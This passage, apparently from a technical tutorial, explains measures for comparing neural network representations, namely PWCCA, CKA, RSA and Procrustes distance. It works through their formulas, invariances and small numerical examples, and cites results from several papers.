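Truncation either keeps a direction in full or drops it. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, 2018) proposed a gradual alternative, projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA).

Morcos and colleagues first compared layers during training with the same layers at the end of training, in convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and recurrent networks for text. Many of the canonical correlations were still changing after a network's performance had reached its final level. They then compared an early checkpoint with one from the middle of training, and selected the 100 most correlated directions and the 100 least correlated. The most correlated directions stayed stable through the rest of training, while the others soon lost their correlation. Morcos and colleagues call the stable part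 signal and the rest noise, and argue that a plain mean of the correlations underestimates similarity because it counts both equally.

PWCCA replaces the plain mean with a weighted one. Let hᵢ be the *i*-th canonical direction in the first network's subspace, scaled to length 1, and let zⱼ be the response vector of that network's unit *j*. The weight of direction *i* is

αᵢ = |hᵢ·z₁| + |hᵢ·z₂| + … + |hᵢ·zₚ|,

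and the score is (α₁ρ₁ + α₂ρ₂ + …)/(α₁ + α₂ + …). A direction gets a large weight if many units respond along it or a few do so strongly.

Morcos and colleagues tested this on artificial data with a known answer. They made pairs of matrices with 200 units and 2,000 inputs. Between 20 and 199 of the dimensions were signal, and the rest were weak noise. The second matrix contained a rotated version of the first one's signal, plus fresh noise. The plain mean fell sharply as the share of signal shrank; with 20 signal dimensions, nine-tenths of its weight is on noise. SVCCA did better, and PWCCA stayed largely steady. But the noise was weak by design, and weighting by size works best in that case. When Kornblith and colleagues later tried to identify corresponding layers in convolutional networks with different initialisations, SVCCA and PWCCA both did far worse than CKA.

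Unlike CCA and SVCCA, PWCCA depends on the individual units. Reordering the units doesn't change the score, because it only reorders the terms in αᵢ. Klabunde and colleagues list PWCCA as not invariant to permutations, but this doesn't fit the formula they give. Rotating the units can change the score, because a rotation preserves sums of squares but not sums of absolute values. Squaring both the projections and the correlations turns the formula into the variance explained by a linear regression, as Kornblith and colleagues show, and removes the dependence on the choice of axes.

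If one network has units x1 and x1 + x2 and another has units x1 and x3, the canonical directions in the first network are x1, with correlation 1, and x2, with correlation 0. Both of the first network's units project onto x1, giving it a weight of 2, and one projects onto x2, giving it a weight of 1. The score is the weighted average of the correlations, 2/3. Rotating the first network's units by 45 degrees changes them to (2x1 + x2)/√2 and x2/√2. Both directions then have a weight of √2, and the score falls to 1/2.

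Despite this sensitivity, PWCCA can't detect units that two networks share, because the weights come from one network only, and the other network's units affect the score only through their subspace. In the example, both networks contain the unit x1. Rotating the second network's units by 45 degrees turns them into (x1 + x3)/√2 and (x3 − x1)/√2. The networks then have no unit in common, but the score is still 2/3. When two subspaces coincide, every correlation is 1 and the weights make no difference, so PWCCA also gives the swapped, rotated and stretched copies a perfect score. Kornblith and colleagues made the measure symmetric by adding the scores from both directions. The symmetric score also depends on the second network's units, but it compares each unit only with the canonical directions of its own network, not with the other network's units.

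## How CKA compares similarities between inputs

CKA works with the rows of a representation matrix (one per input), while CCA and its variants work with the columns (one per unit). For each network, CKA measures how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of inputs, then compares the two tables of similarities. Both tables cover the same inputs in the same order, so their entries correspond without any matching of units, even if one layer is wider than the other.

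### The Gram matrix

The simplest measure of similarity between two inputs is the dot product of their rows. It is positive if the two points lie in similar directions from the centre of the cloud, zero if the directions are at right angles, and negative if they are roughly opposite. The Gram matrix XXᵀ contains these dot products for all pairs of inputs. It is always *n* × *n*, however many units the layer has.

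Here are the Gram matrices of two of the four small matrices, the original and the stretched copy:

| Input | Original | Stretched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0, 0, −0.5) | (2.5, 2, −2, −2.5) |
| 2 | (0, 0.5, −0.5, 0) | (2, 2.5, −2.5, −2) |
| 3 | (0, −0.5, 0.5, 0) | (−2, −2.5, 2.5, 2) |
| 4 | (−0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | (−2.5, −2, 2, 2.5) |

In the original, inputs 1 and 2 are neighbouring corners of a square and have a dot product of 0. In the stretched copy they both lie far out at the same end of the long axis, and their dot product is 2.

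The swapped and rotated copies have the same Gram matrix as the original. This holds for any rotation Q, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, if two matrices of the same size have the same Gram matrix, one is a rotation of the other. A Gram matrix therefore determines the arrangement of the inputs except for its orientation relative to the units' axes.

Multiplying each entry of one Gram matrix by the corresponding entry of the other and adding up the products gives a measure of their similarity. This sum is the dot product of the two matrices when each is written as a vector of *n*² numbers. Kornblith and colleagues begin their derivation of CKA by observing that the same sum can also be computed from the units.

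Each entry of XXᵀ is itself a sum over units. Writing out both sums, the total has one term, X_ia X_ja Y_ib Y_jb, for every pair of inputs *i* and *j* and every pair of units *a* (from the first network) and *b* (from the second). Now fix *a* and *b* and add over the inputs first. The result is the product of two identical sums, each equal to the dot product of column *a* of X with column *b* of Y. Therefore

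⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ = the sum over all *a* and *b* of (x_a · y_b)² = ‖YᵀX‖²,

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. Comparing all pairs of inputs gives the same total as comparing all pairs of units.

The sum in CKA includes the squared dot product of every unit in one network with every unit in the other, so it can't show which units match. Comparing the original with itself gives squared dot products of 1, 0, 0 and 1, while comparing it with the rotated copy gives four values of 0.5. Both add up to 2, although only the first comparison involves units that match.

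The identity also saves computation. The 16-by-16 convolutional layer from earlier, with 256,000 rows and 64 columns, has a Gram matrix of about 65.5 billion entries, while YᵀX has 4,096.

### From the dot product to CKA

If the columns are centred, x_a · y_b is the covariance of the two units multiplied by *n* − 1. Dividing the total by (*n* − 1)² therefore gives the sum of the squared covariances between the networks' units. This is the simplest case of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues proposed in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. The general formula is

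HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH)/(*n* − 1)².

K and L are tables of similarities between inputs, one for each network, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. H is the centring matrix, which equals the identity minus a matrix filled with 1/*n*. The kernel is the function that turns two rows into a similarity. With the linear kernel, which is the dot product, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, and H has no further effect if the columns of X and Y are already centred. A linear HSIC of zero means only that no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other. With some richer kernels, a population HSIC of zero implies full independence.

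HSIC depends on the overall size of the activations, so doubling every activation in one network quadruples it. CKA removes this dependence by dividing by each network's HSIC with itself:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)).

For the linear kernel, the factors of *n* − 1 cancel, leaving

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖).

*Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) describes CKA as essentially measuring the angle between two Gram matrices. The score is the cosine of that angle. It can't be negative, because the numerator is a sum of squares, and it is 1 only if one Gram matrix is a multiple of the other, which means the two point clouds have the same shape up to rotation and overall size. Kornblith and colleagues note that linear CKA is equivalent to the RV coefficient, published in 1976, and to a congruence coefficient that Tucker introduced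 in 1951.

Normalisation made a large difference in Kornblith and colleagues' test of finding corresponding layers. They paired each layer in one of ten CIFAR-10 networks with the highest-scoring layer in another, and the match was correct 22.2% of the time with linear HSIC and 99.3% with linear CKA. But *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), which compares several monkeys' brain recordings and several models with one another, finds that normalising the scale makes it harder to rank the pairs correctly by similarity, particularly when there are few recordings.

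A theorem shows that CCA is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. CKA can still distinguish between two such layers because their Gram matrices can differ. High CKA scores for such layers need careful interpretation, however, because ordinary CKA also gives high scores to unrelated random matrices when units far outnumber inputs. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) corrects this bias with a debiased version of CKA.

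### Scoring the small matrices

The original's columns x1 and x2 have length 1 and are uncorrelated, so XᵀX is the identity and its norm is √2. The stretched copy has columns 3x1 and x2, whose only nonzero dot products with the original's columns are 3 and 1, so the numerator is 3² + 1² = 10. YᵀY has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(81 + 1) = √82. The score is 10/(√2 · √82) = 10/√164, or about 0.78.

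The table also includes the matrix with columns x1 and x3 from the CCA discussion, and the two versions of it that caused problems for SVCCA.

| Compared with the original | ‖YᵀX‖² | ‖YᵀY‖ | CKA | Mean CCA | SVCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 2 | √2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated | 2 | √2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched | 10 | √82 | 0.78 | 1 | 1 |
| Columns x1 and x3 | 1 | √2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Columns 10x1 and x3 | 100 | √10,001 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
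| Columns x1 and 10x3 | 1 | √10,001 | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0 |

Among the three altered copies, only the stretched one scores differently under CKA than under CCA. In the last two rows, CKA moves in the same direction as SVCCA but doesn't jump at a threshold. CKA reaches only 0.71 for the matrix with columns 10x1 and x3 because that matrix varies almost entirely in one direction, while the original varies equally in two.

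### The connection to neuroscience

Neuroscientists had the same problem comparing systems, because a neuron recorded in one animal has no known counterpart in another animal or in an artificial network. In 2008 Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), which makes a table for each system of the similarities or distances between its responses to each pair of stimuli, and then compares the tables. According to Klabunde and colleagues, the original version measured the similarity of two responses by their Pearson correlation and compared the tables by Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the entries.

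With a different choice of distance and comparison, RSA becomes the same method as linear CKA. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, considers RSA with squared Euclidean distances, comparing the tables by the cosine of the angle between them. The squared distance between inputs *i* and *j* is

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij,

where K is the Gram matrix. The first term is constant along each row of the table and the second is constant down each column, so centring both the rows and the columns removes them. What remains is −2 times the centred Gram matrix. Both networks' tables acquire the same factor of −2, which has no effect on the cosine. RSA with these choices therefore gives the same score as linear CKA, provided that one centres the distance tables.

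Many uses of RSA omit the centring, which inflates the score. Distances are never negative, so two tables of distances always resemble each other to some extent. Suppose one network has a single unit with responses −1, 0 and 1 to three inputs, and another has a single unit with responses 1, −2 and 1. The units are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between the three pairs of inputs are 1, 4 and 1 in the first network and 9, 0 and 9 in the second. The uncentred score is the cosine of these two sets of distances, 18/(√18 · √162), or 1/3. Williams reports that no arrangement of three points in the plane gives an uncentred score below 1/3.

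The original form of RSA is not invariant to rotation. It uses the Pearson correlation between two responses, which subtracts each response's average across units, and rotating the units can change that average. RSA still can't show which units match, because its score stays the same when the units are reordered or rotated in any way that preserves the average.

### What the RBF kernel changes

Kornblith and colleagues also tested CKA with the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs as

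k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²).

The similarity is 1 for two inputs with identical responses and falls towards 0 as their responses move apart. The bandwidth σ determines how quickly it falls. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs, so that rescaling the whole layer doesn't change the score. If σ equals the median distance, a pair at that distance has a similarity of 0.61, and a pair three times as far apart has a similarity of 0.01. Any further separation makes almost no difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* notes that with a small bandwidth, the score mostly reflects which inputs are close neighbours, not how the inputs are arranged overall.

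The choice of kernel had little effect in the layer-finding test unless the bandwidth σ was very small. Accuracy was 99.3% with σ at 0.8 of the median distance and 99.1% at 0.4, compared with 99.3% for linear CKA. Accuracy fell to 80.6% at 0.2. At that bandwidth, two inputs separated by the median distance have a similarity below 0.00001, so most pairs contribute almost nothing.

Alvarez, in *Gaussian RBF Centered Kernel Alignment (CKA) in the Large-Bandwidth Limit*, proves that RBF CKA converges to linear CKA as σ grows. A large σ makes the exponent small, and exp(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small. Centring removes the constant 1 and leaves a multiple of the squared distance. Centred squared distances are equivalent to dot products, as in the comparison with RSA. The difference between the two CKA scores shrinks in proportion to 1/σ². Alvarez also shows that the ratio of the largest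 distance between inputs to the median distance roughly marks where the scores begin to agree. In layers with many dimensions, this ratio is often close to 1 because most distances are similar, so RBF CKA with a bandwidth well above the median distance adds little to linear CKA.

The RBF kernel depends only on distances between inputs, so this version of CKA is rotation-invariant too.

### How variance weights the score

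The singular value decomposition that SVCCA uses for truncation also shows which parts of a representation CKA emphasises. Let uᵢ be the principal directions of X over the inputs, and λᵢ the squared singular values, which are proportional to the variance along each direction. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same for Y. The Gram matrix of X is then λ₁u₁u₁ᵀ + λ₂u₂u₂ᵀ + …, and substituting this and the corresponding sum for Y into the formula for CKA gives

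CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)² / (√(Σᵢ λᵢ²) · √(Σⱼ μⱼ²)).

The mean squared canonical correlation, with *p* the number of dimensions in the smaller subspace, is

CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / *p*.

CCA and CKA both sum the squared cosines between every principal direction of one layer and every principal direction of the other. CCA weights all pairs equally, while CKA multiplies each squared cosine by the variances of the two directions. If all the variances are equal and both layers have *p* dimensions, the two scores are the same.

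CKA in effect weights each direction that two networks share by the square of its variance. In a pair of layers with 100 dimensions each, the first direction might have a variance of 10 and the other 99 a variance of 1 each. The first direction then accounts for only 9% of the total variance. If the networks share only this direction and all their other directions are uncorrelated, CKA is 100/(100 + 99), or about 0.50, and the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.01. If they share the other 99 directions but not the first, CKA is still about 0.50, but the mean squared canonical correlation is 0.99. A CKA of 0.5 could therefore mean that two networks share almost none of their directions or almost all of them. In layers where a few directions carry most of the variance, a high CKA score mostly reflects agreement in those few directions.

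*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) demonstrates this by gradually adjusting artificial data to raise their CKA with brain recordings. The recordings' highest-variance component appeared in the artificial data at the lowest score, and the lower-variance components appeared only at higher scores. The order was the same when random numbers with matching variances replaced the recordings, so it came from the variances and not from anything specific to brain activity.

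The weighting can also hide similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two representations that are identical except that one also contains strong, irrelevant noise. As the noise grows, CKA falls to at most order √(*k*/*P*), for a representation with *k* dimensions and *P* inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this is about 0.1. A few inputs that lie far from the rest can dominate CKA in a similar way, so it can be manipulated by moving a handful of points.

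The effect is milder in many datasets. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compares CKA with a Pearson-based RSA across brain regions during scene perception. CKA gave relatively higher scores to one area of visual cortex and lower scores to the early visual areas, which the paper attributes to CKA's sensitivity to dominant components. The two measures still had a correlation of 0.91 across regions.

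### How much two CIFAR-10 networks share

Kornblith and colleagues used the same decomposition to find which directions two networks with different initialisations share. Multiplying a principal direction uᵢ by its own network's Gram matrix only changes its length, since XXᵀuᵢ = λᵢuᵢ. They multiplied uᵢ by the other network's Gram matrix instead, and recorded the length of the result and the cosine of its angle with uᵢ. If the networks share a direction, the length should be close to λᵢ and the cosine close to 1. The numerator of CKA is the sum of λᵢuᵢᵀYYᵀuᵢ over all directions, so this analysis shows which directions contribute most to a score.

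The two Gram matrices acted similarly only on directions with large variance, and the shared subspace had far fewer dimensions than the layer. In the last pooled layer, which averages each channel over all positions just before the final classification, the shared subspace had about 10 dimensions out of 64, close to the number of classes in CIFAR-10, which is ten.

The figure of 10 comes from inspecting a plot for one pair of networks, not from a formal test, and it has no sharp cut-off. It is consistent with the earlier SVCCA result that 25 directions were enough to preserve nearly all the accuracy of a 512-unit layer. Kornblith and colleagues also computed CKA separately within each class, using a somewhat larger network design, and averaged the results. The scores were similar to those from all the images together, so the networks must arrange images of the same class in similar ways,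 as well as agreeing about which class each image belongs to. But neither result gives much information about the other 50 or so dimensions of the pooled layer, where two networks could differ a great deal and still have a high CKA.

### Why ignore rotations but not stretching

Kornblith and colleagues justify CKA's invariances mainly by how networks learn. In the simplest case, a linear model with weights w uses a layer's activations X to make predictions Xw. If e is the vector of prediction errors, one step of gradient descent on squared loss with step size η changes the weights by −ηXᵀe and so changes the predictions by −ηXXᵀe. The activations affect this change only through their Gram matrix, XXᵀ.

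If we replace X with XA for some invertible matrix A and start from the weights A⁻¹w, the initial predictions are the same, but the first step changes them by −ηXAAᵀXᵀe. This equals the original change for every possible error only if XAAᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, which requires A to be a rotation when no unit is a weighted sum of the others. Rotating the layer therefore doesn't affect how the predictions change during training, but stretching it does. With the stretched copy from the small example, the model corrects errors along x1 nine times as fast as errors along x2, while with the original it corrects both at the same rate. If training stops early, the two models will have learned different things.

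In practice, nobody adjusts the initial weights to compensate for a rotation. Kornblith and colleagues therefore assume a rotationally symmetric initialisation, such as independent Gaussian weights with equal variance, so that any rotation of the weights is as likely as the weights themselves. Training on rotated activations then has the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. This is not true of linear maps in general.

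The claim that rotating the inputs leaves the course of gradient descent unchanged comes from work on linear models. It extends to deep networks when a fixed rotation is applied to a layer's finished activations and the next operation multiplies them by weights, because those weights can absorb the rotation. The optimiser must also treat all directions alike. Plain gradient descent does, but Adam does not, because it adjusts the step size for each weight separately. The argument covers only how later layers learn from the activations. The layer itself produces them by applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately, and Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue in *Contravariance Theory* that this can give the units' own axes a special status.

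The view that stretching should count also has some direct support. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to translate English into German, and repeated the layer-finding test on their 12 sublayers. Each sublayer includes a step that multiplies every unit by its own learned factor. This step doesn't affect CCA, whose accuracy (using the mean squared correlation) was 87.8% both before and after it. The accuracy of linear CKA rose from 78.6% to 95.6%, so the learned factors contain information that is consistent across seeds. But CCA was more accurate than linear CKA at two later points in the sublayer (95.3% against 86.0%, and 95.2% against 73.6%), so weighting by variance isn't always the best way to use information about scale.

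CKA counts a stretched copy as different even in ReLU networks, where such a rescaling can leave the network's function unchanged. A rotation-invariant measure like CKA cannot also be invariant to separate rescalings of each axis without being invariant to all invertible linear maps, as CCA is, because the singular value decomposition breaks every such map into a rotation, a rescaling of each axis and another rotation. Klabunde and colleagues mention a variant of CKA by Godfrey and colleagues whose invariances are instead chosen to match the permutations and positive rescalings that ReLU allows.

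## How Procrustes distance works

Procrustes distance compares two clouds of points directly, whereas CKA compares their tables of dot products. The Procrustes method rotates one cloud until it lies as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining gap. This version of the method allows only rotation, not stretching.

The first step is to centre each matrix and divide it by its Frobenius norm, so that both clouds sit at the origin and have the same overall size, ‖X‖ = ‖Y‖ = 1. The distance is then

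d(X, Y) = the minimum of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q.

The squared norm ‖X − YQ‖² is the sum of the squared distances between each input's point in one cloud and its point in the other. Without the division by the norm, the result also includes differences in overall size.

### Finding the best rotation

Peter Schönemann published an exact solution to this problem in 1966, so there is no need to search through rotations. Rotating Y doesn't change its norm, so expanding the square gives

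‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ) = 2 − 2 tr(XᵀYQ).

The trace, tr(XᵀYQ), is the dot product of X and YQ when each is written as one long vector. The closest rotation is therefore the one that maximizes this trace.

Let XᵀY = USVᵀ be the singular value decomposition, with singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on the diagonal of S. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so

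tr(XᵀYQ) = tr(USVᵀQ) = tr(SVᵀQU) = σ₁z₁₁ + σ₂z₂₂ + …,

where the zᵢᵢ are the diagonal entries of Z = VᵀQU. Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its columns have length 1, which means that no entry can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1, which makes Z the identity and gives Q = VUᵀ. (Williams and colleagues print UVᵀ when they state this result, but their proof gives VUᵀ.)

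The largest possible trace is σ₁ + σ₂ + …, which is called the nuclear norm of XᵀY. Writing it as *s*, we get

d(X, Y) = √(2 − 2s).

Because X and Y have norm 1, *s* is also the cosine of the angle between X and the best rotation of Y, and it lies between 0 and 1. The distance is therefore 0 when one cloud is a rotated copy of the other, and √2 (about 1.41) when no unit in one network is correlated with any unit in the other.

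### Scoring the small matrices

In the running example, the original has norm √2 and the stretched copy has norm √10. After both are scaled to norm 1, XᵀY has 3/√20 and 1/√20 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. These diagonal entries are its singular values, and their sum is 4/√20, or about 0.89. The distance is therefore √(2 − 8/√20), or about 0.46. It is above zero because no rotation can turn the stretched rectangle back into a square.

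| Compared with the original | Singular values of XᵀY | Cosine *s* | Procrustes distance | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Stretched | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Columns x1 and x3 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Columns 10x1 and x3 | 0.70, 0 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Columns x1 and 10x3 | 0.07, 0 | 0.07 | 1.36 | 0.007 |

Papers report the same comparison on different scales, so a "Procrustes score" is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used. Ding and colleagues use the squared distance, which runs from 0 to 2 and is 0.21 for the stretched copy. Williams and colleagues often use the angle whose cosine is *s*, here about 27 degrees. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* rescales the angle to a similarity score between 0 and 1, here 0.70.

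### Layers of different widths

If one layer has more units than the other, X and YQ have different numbers of columns and we can't subtract them. Williams and colleagues suggested either reducing both layers to the same number of principal components or adding columns of zeros to the narrower one. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that the nuclear-norm formula makes both steps unnecessary. XᵀY has singular values even when it isn't square, so we can still compute √(2 − 2s). Adding zero columns gives the same result, because they don't change the distances between inputs and add only zeros to the singular values. Reducing the layers to principal components can change the result, because it may discard variance.

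For example, if a layer's only unit is x1, comparing it with the original gives an XᵀY with the single row (0.71, 0), so *s* is 0.71 and the distance is 0.77. A layer with four units, in which x1 and x2 each appear twice, has a distance of 0 from the original, even though two units can't match four one to one.

The formula works for any pair of widths because the distance depends only on the two Gram matrices, which are the same size. Harvey and colleagues prove that it equals the Bures distance between them, a measure that also appears in quantum information theory and in the study of optimal transport. If K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the squared Bures distance is

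tr K + tr L − 2 tr((K^½ L K^½)^½),

where K^½ is the matrix square root. The first two terms equal ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖². For the third, the singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX, and this matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as K^½ L K^½. So one can compute Procrustes distance without finding a rotation at all. Like CKA, it is a comparison of Gram matrices, but it measures the distance between them differently.

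### Why CKA and Procrustes weight directions differently

Procrustes distance and CKA both use the singular values of XᵀY. Procrustes adds them up, while the numerator of CKA, ‖XᵀY‖², is the sum of their squares. If the matrices haven't been scaled, Procrustes divides its sum by ‖X‖ · ‖Y‖, and CKA divides by ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖.

Suppose two layers have the same variances λ₁, λ₂, … along their principal directions, and that they share some directions exactly while the rest are uncorrelated. Each shared direction then contributes λᵢ to the Procrustes cosine and λᵢ² to CKA:

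- *s* = (sum of λᵢ over the shared directions) / (sum of all λᵢ)
- CKA = (sum of λᵢ² over the shared directions) / (sum of all λᵢ²)

*Differentiable Optimization* derives the same formulas, as approximations, for brain recordings in which one principal component is replaced with noise of equal variance. These approximations fit the computed scores well in five datasets.

Procrustes can tell apart the two cases that CKA couldn't in the previous section's example, where one direction has a variance of 10 and the other 99 have a variance of 1:

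| Directions shared | CKA | Mean squared CCA | Procrustes cosine | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 1.35 |
| All but the first | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.43 |

The Procrustes cosine is the share of the variance in the common directions. It gives more weight to high-variance directions than CCA, which ignores variance, and less than CKA, which squares it.

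The distance is also sensitive to small differences because it involves a square root. If two layers share a direction that holds 99% of the variance but differ in the direction that holds the remaining 1%, their CKA is 0.9999, which looks like a perfect match, while their Procrustes distance is 0.14, a tenth of its maximum.

*Differentiable Optimization* also ran its experiment on adjusted artificial data with Procrustes in place of CKA, and the data picked up low-variance components at much lower scores. Part of this difference comes from the scales of the two scores, since converting CKA to an angle also made it more sensitive to those components. In one dataset, a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but not the other way round. In general, though, a high Procrustes score doesn't guarantee a high CKA. If two layers each have one direction with a variance of 100 and 9,999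 with a variance of 1, and share all but the first, their Procrustes cosine is 0.99 and their CKA is 0.50.

Harvey and colleagues show that CKA and the Procrustes cosine, *s*, constrain each other only loosely. For layers with *r* dimensions each, *s*² can be as low as CKA/*r*, so with 100 dimensions and a CKA of 0.5, the cosine can be as low as about 0.07. They also found that the scores differed two- to threefold in simulations, and concluded that researchers shouldn't treat the measures as interchangeable.

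### Why it matters that Procrustes is a metric

A metric is a distance that behaves like distance in ordinary space. It is zero only between things that count as the same (here, matrices that are rotations of each other after centring and scaling), and it is the same in both directions. It also satisfies the triangle inequality, which says that going from X to Y by way of a third network Z is never shorter than going directly:

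d(X, Y) ≤ d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

To prove this for Procrustes distance, let R be the rotation that brings Z closest to X, and T the one that brings Y closest to Z. Applying T and then R to Y is also a rotation, though perhaps not the best one for matching X. Therefore

d(X, Y) ≤ ‖X − YTR‖ ≤ ‖X − ZR‖ + ‖ZR − YTR‖ = ‖X − ZR‖ + ‖Z − YT‖ = d(X, Z) + d(Z, Y).

The second step is the triangle inequality for ordinary distance. The third holds because rotating two matrices by the same R doesn't change the distance between them.

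Subtracting a similarity score from 1 doesn't generally give a metric. Consider three networks with one unit each: x1, (x1 + x2)/√2 and x2, where x1 and x2 are uncorrelated. The canonical correlation between the middle network and each of the others is 0.71, so subtracting it from 1 gives a distance of 0.29 in both cases. But the distance between x1 and x2 is 1, which is more than the sum of those two distances, 0.58. A clustering algorithm could therefore put two uncorrelated networks in the same group because both are close to the middle one. With a metric, any two networks within a distance *r* of a cluster's centre are at most 2*r* apart.

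Squaring the Procrustes distance can break the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues checked how often this happens in practice, using 1 − s, which is half the squared distance. Among 48 regions of the mouse brain, 17 of the 1,128 pairs were involved in at least one violation. In the first layer of a large collection of image classifiers, 10,128 of 100,000 sampled pairs were. Replacing 1 − s with the angle, which is a metric, changed some details of how the brain regions clustered, but the two resulting trees were about 85% similar. The same correction works for CKA, since the angle whose cosine is CKA is also a metric.

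A metric also makes it easier to place many networks on one map. Williams and colleagues assigned each brain region or classifier a point in Euclidean space so that the distances between points approximated the Procrustes angles. About 20 dimensions were enough for a good fit. Two dimensions, often used for plots, distorted the distances badly.

In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) instead rotate a whole collection of networks into a shared space. They pad each matrix with zeros to the width of the largest, average the matrices, rotate every network towards the average, and repeat until the average settles. When they applied the rotations for 21 image classifiers to 5,000 new images, the point nearest to an image's point in another network belonged to the same image between 64% and 87% of the time, depending on the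 classifier, compared with 0.02% by chance. The rotations therefore carry over, at least in part, to images they weren't fitted to. But the networks' values along each axis of the shared space had average correlations of only 0.35 to 0.53, so the networks still differed considerably after rotation.

### From rotations to all linear maps

Williams and colleagues call their family of distances generalised shape metrics. The proof of the triangle inequality used only the facts that combining or reversing rotations gives another rotation and that rotations preserve distances. Any smaller set of rotations with the same properties, such as the permutations, also gives a metric. For convolutional layers, Williams and colleagues combined rotations of the channels with shifts of the image. The best shifts were usually close to zero, so they dropped the shifts, which leaves ordinary Procrustes distance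 with one column per channel.

Extending the family to all invertible linear maps takes more work, because these maps can change distances and the proof would fail. Williams and colleagues therefore transform each matrix before looking for a rotation. For a centred matrix X, they compute

X(αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−½)),

where α is between 0 and 1. This changes a principal direction's singular value from *t* to αt + (1 − α). At α = 1 nothing changes, and the result is Procrustes distance. At α = 0 every direction gets the same length, a step known as whitening, and only the subspace matters. The cosine *s* is then the mean canonical correlation, so CCA amounts to a Procrustes comparison of whitened layers. Values in between shrink the differences in variance without removing them. Some whitening short of α = 0 is often necessary in practice, since full whitening breaks down when a layer has directions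 with no variance.

In the running example, the distance between the original and the stretched copy is 0.46 at α = 1, 0.32 at α = 0.5 and 0 at α = 0. The distance at α = 0.5 depends on the size of the activations. It rises to 0.44 if we multiply both matrices by 10 before whitening, because adding 1 − α makes less difference to large singular values. Researchers who use an intermediate α therefore need to put all the layers on a common scale first.

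### The best rotation pairs directions

The solution Q = VUᵀ pairs weighted sums of one network's units with weighted sums of the other's. Let uᵢ and vᵢ be the *i*-th columns of U and V. Each column is a set of weights on one network's units, and the rotation lines up the weighted sums Yvᵢ and Xuᵢ. Their dot product is σᵢ, and each sum is uncorrelated with all the other network's sums except its partner. CCA also pairs weighted sums, but it chooses them for their correlation, while Procrustes chooses them for their covariance, so it tends to put directions with large variance first.

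These weighted sums generally mix many units. For the swapped copy, the best rotation is a permutation that exchanges the two columns. For the rotated copy, every entry of Q is 0.71 or −0.71, so each unit of the original lines up with an equal mixture of both units in the copy. The distance is 0 in both cases. Inspecting Q would reveal the difference between the two copies, but only because the copies are exact. For two trained networks, Q is the rotation that minimizes the total gap, and a large entry in Q doesn't show that two units respond alike.

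Q is not unique if some singular values are 0, because rotating the corresponding directions among themselves leaves the distance unchanged. In a layer with 64 units where 50 singular values are 0, the data determine the alignment of only 14 directions. In practice, singular values are rarely exactly 0, but when many are close to 0, small changes in the choice of inputs can change much of Q.

In *Soft Matching Distance*, Khosla and Williams (2023) applied a random rotation to the 64 filters in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of the original filters detect edges, but hardly any of the rotated ones do. The Procrustes distance between the original and rotated filters' responses, measured before the nonlinearity, is still 0.

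## Why these measures cannot reveal matching units

The Procrustes distance between AlexNet's filters and the rotated copy is zero because rotation doesn't change the distance. Reordering the units doesn't change it either, but these two invariances have very different consequences for finding matching units.

### Ignoring order and ignoring rotation

A score that doesn't depend on the order of the units can't show which unit matches which. If unit 17 in one network matches unit 203 in the other, renumbering the second network's units gives unit 203 a new number but doesn't change the score. Little information is lost, because the numbering is arbitrary. Such a score can still depend on whether good matches exist.

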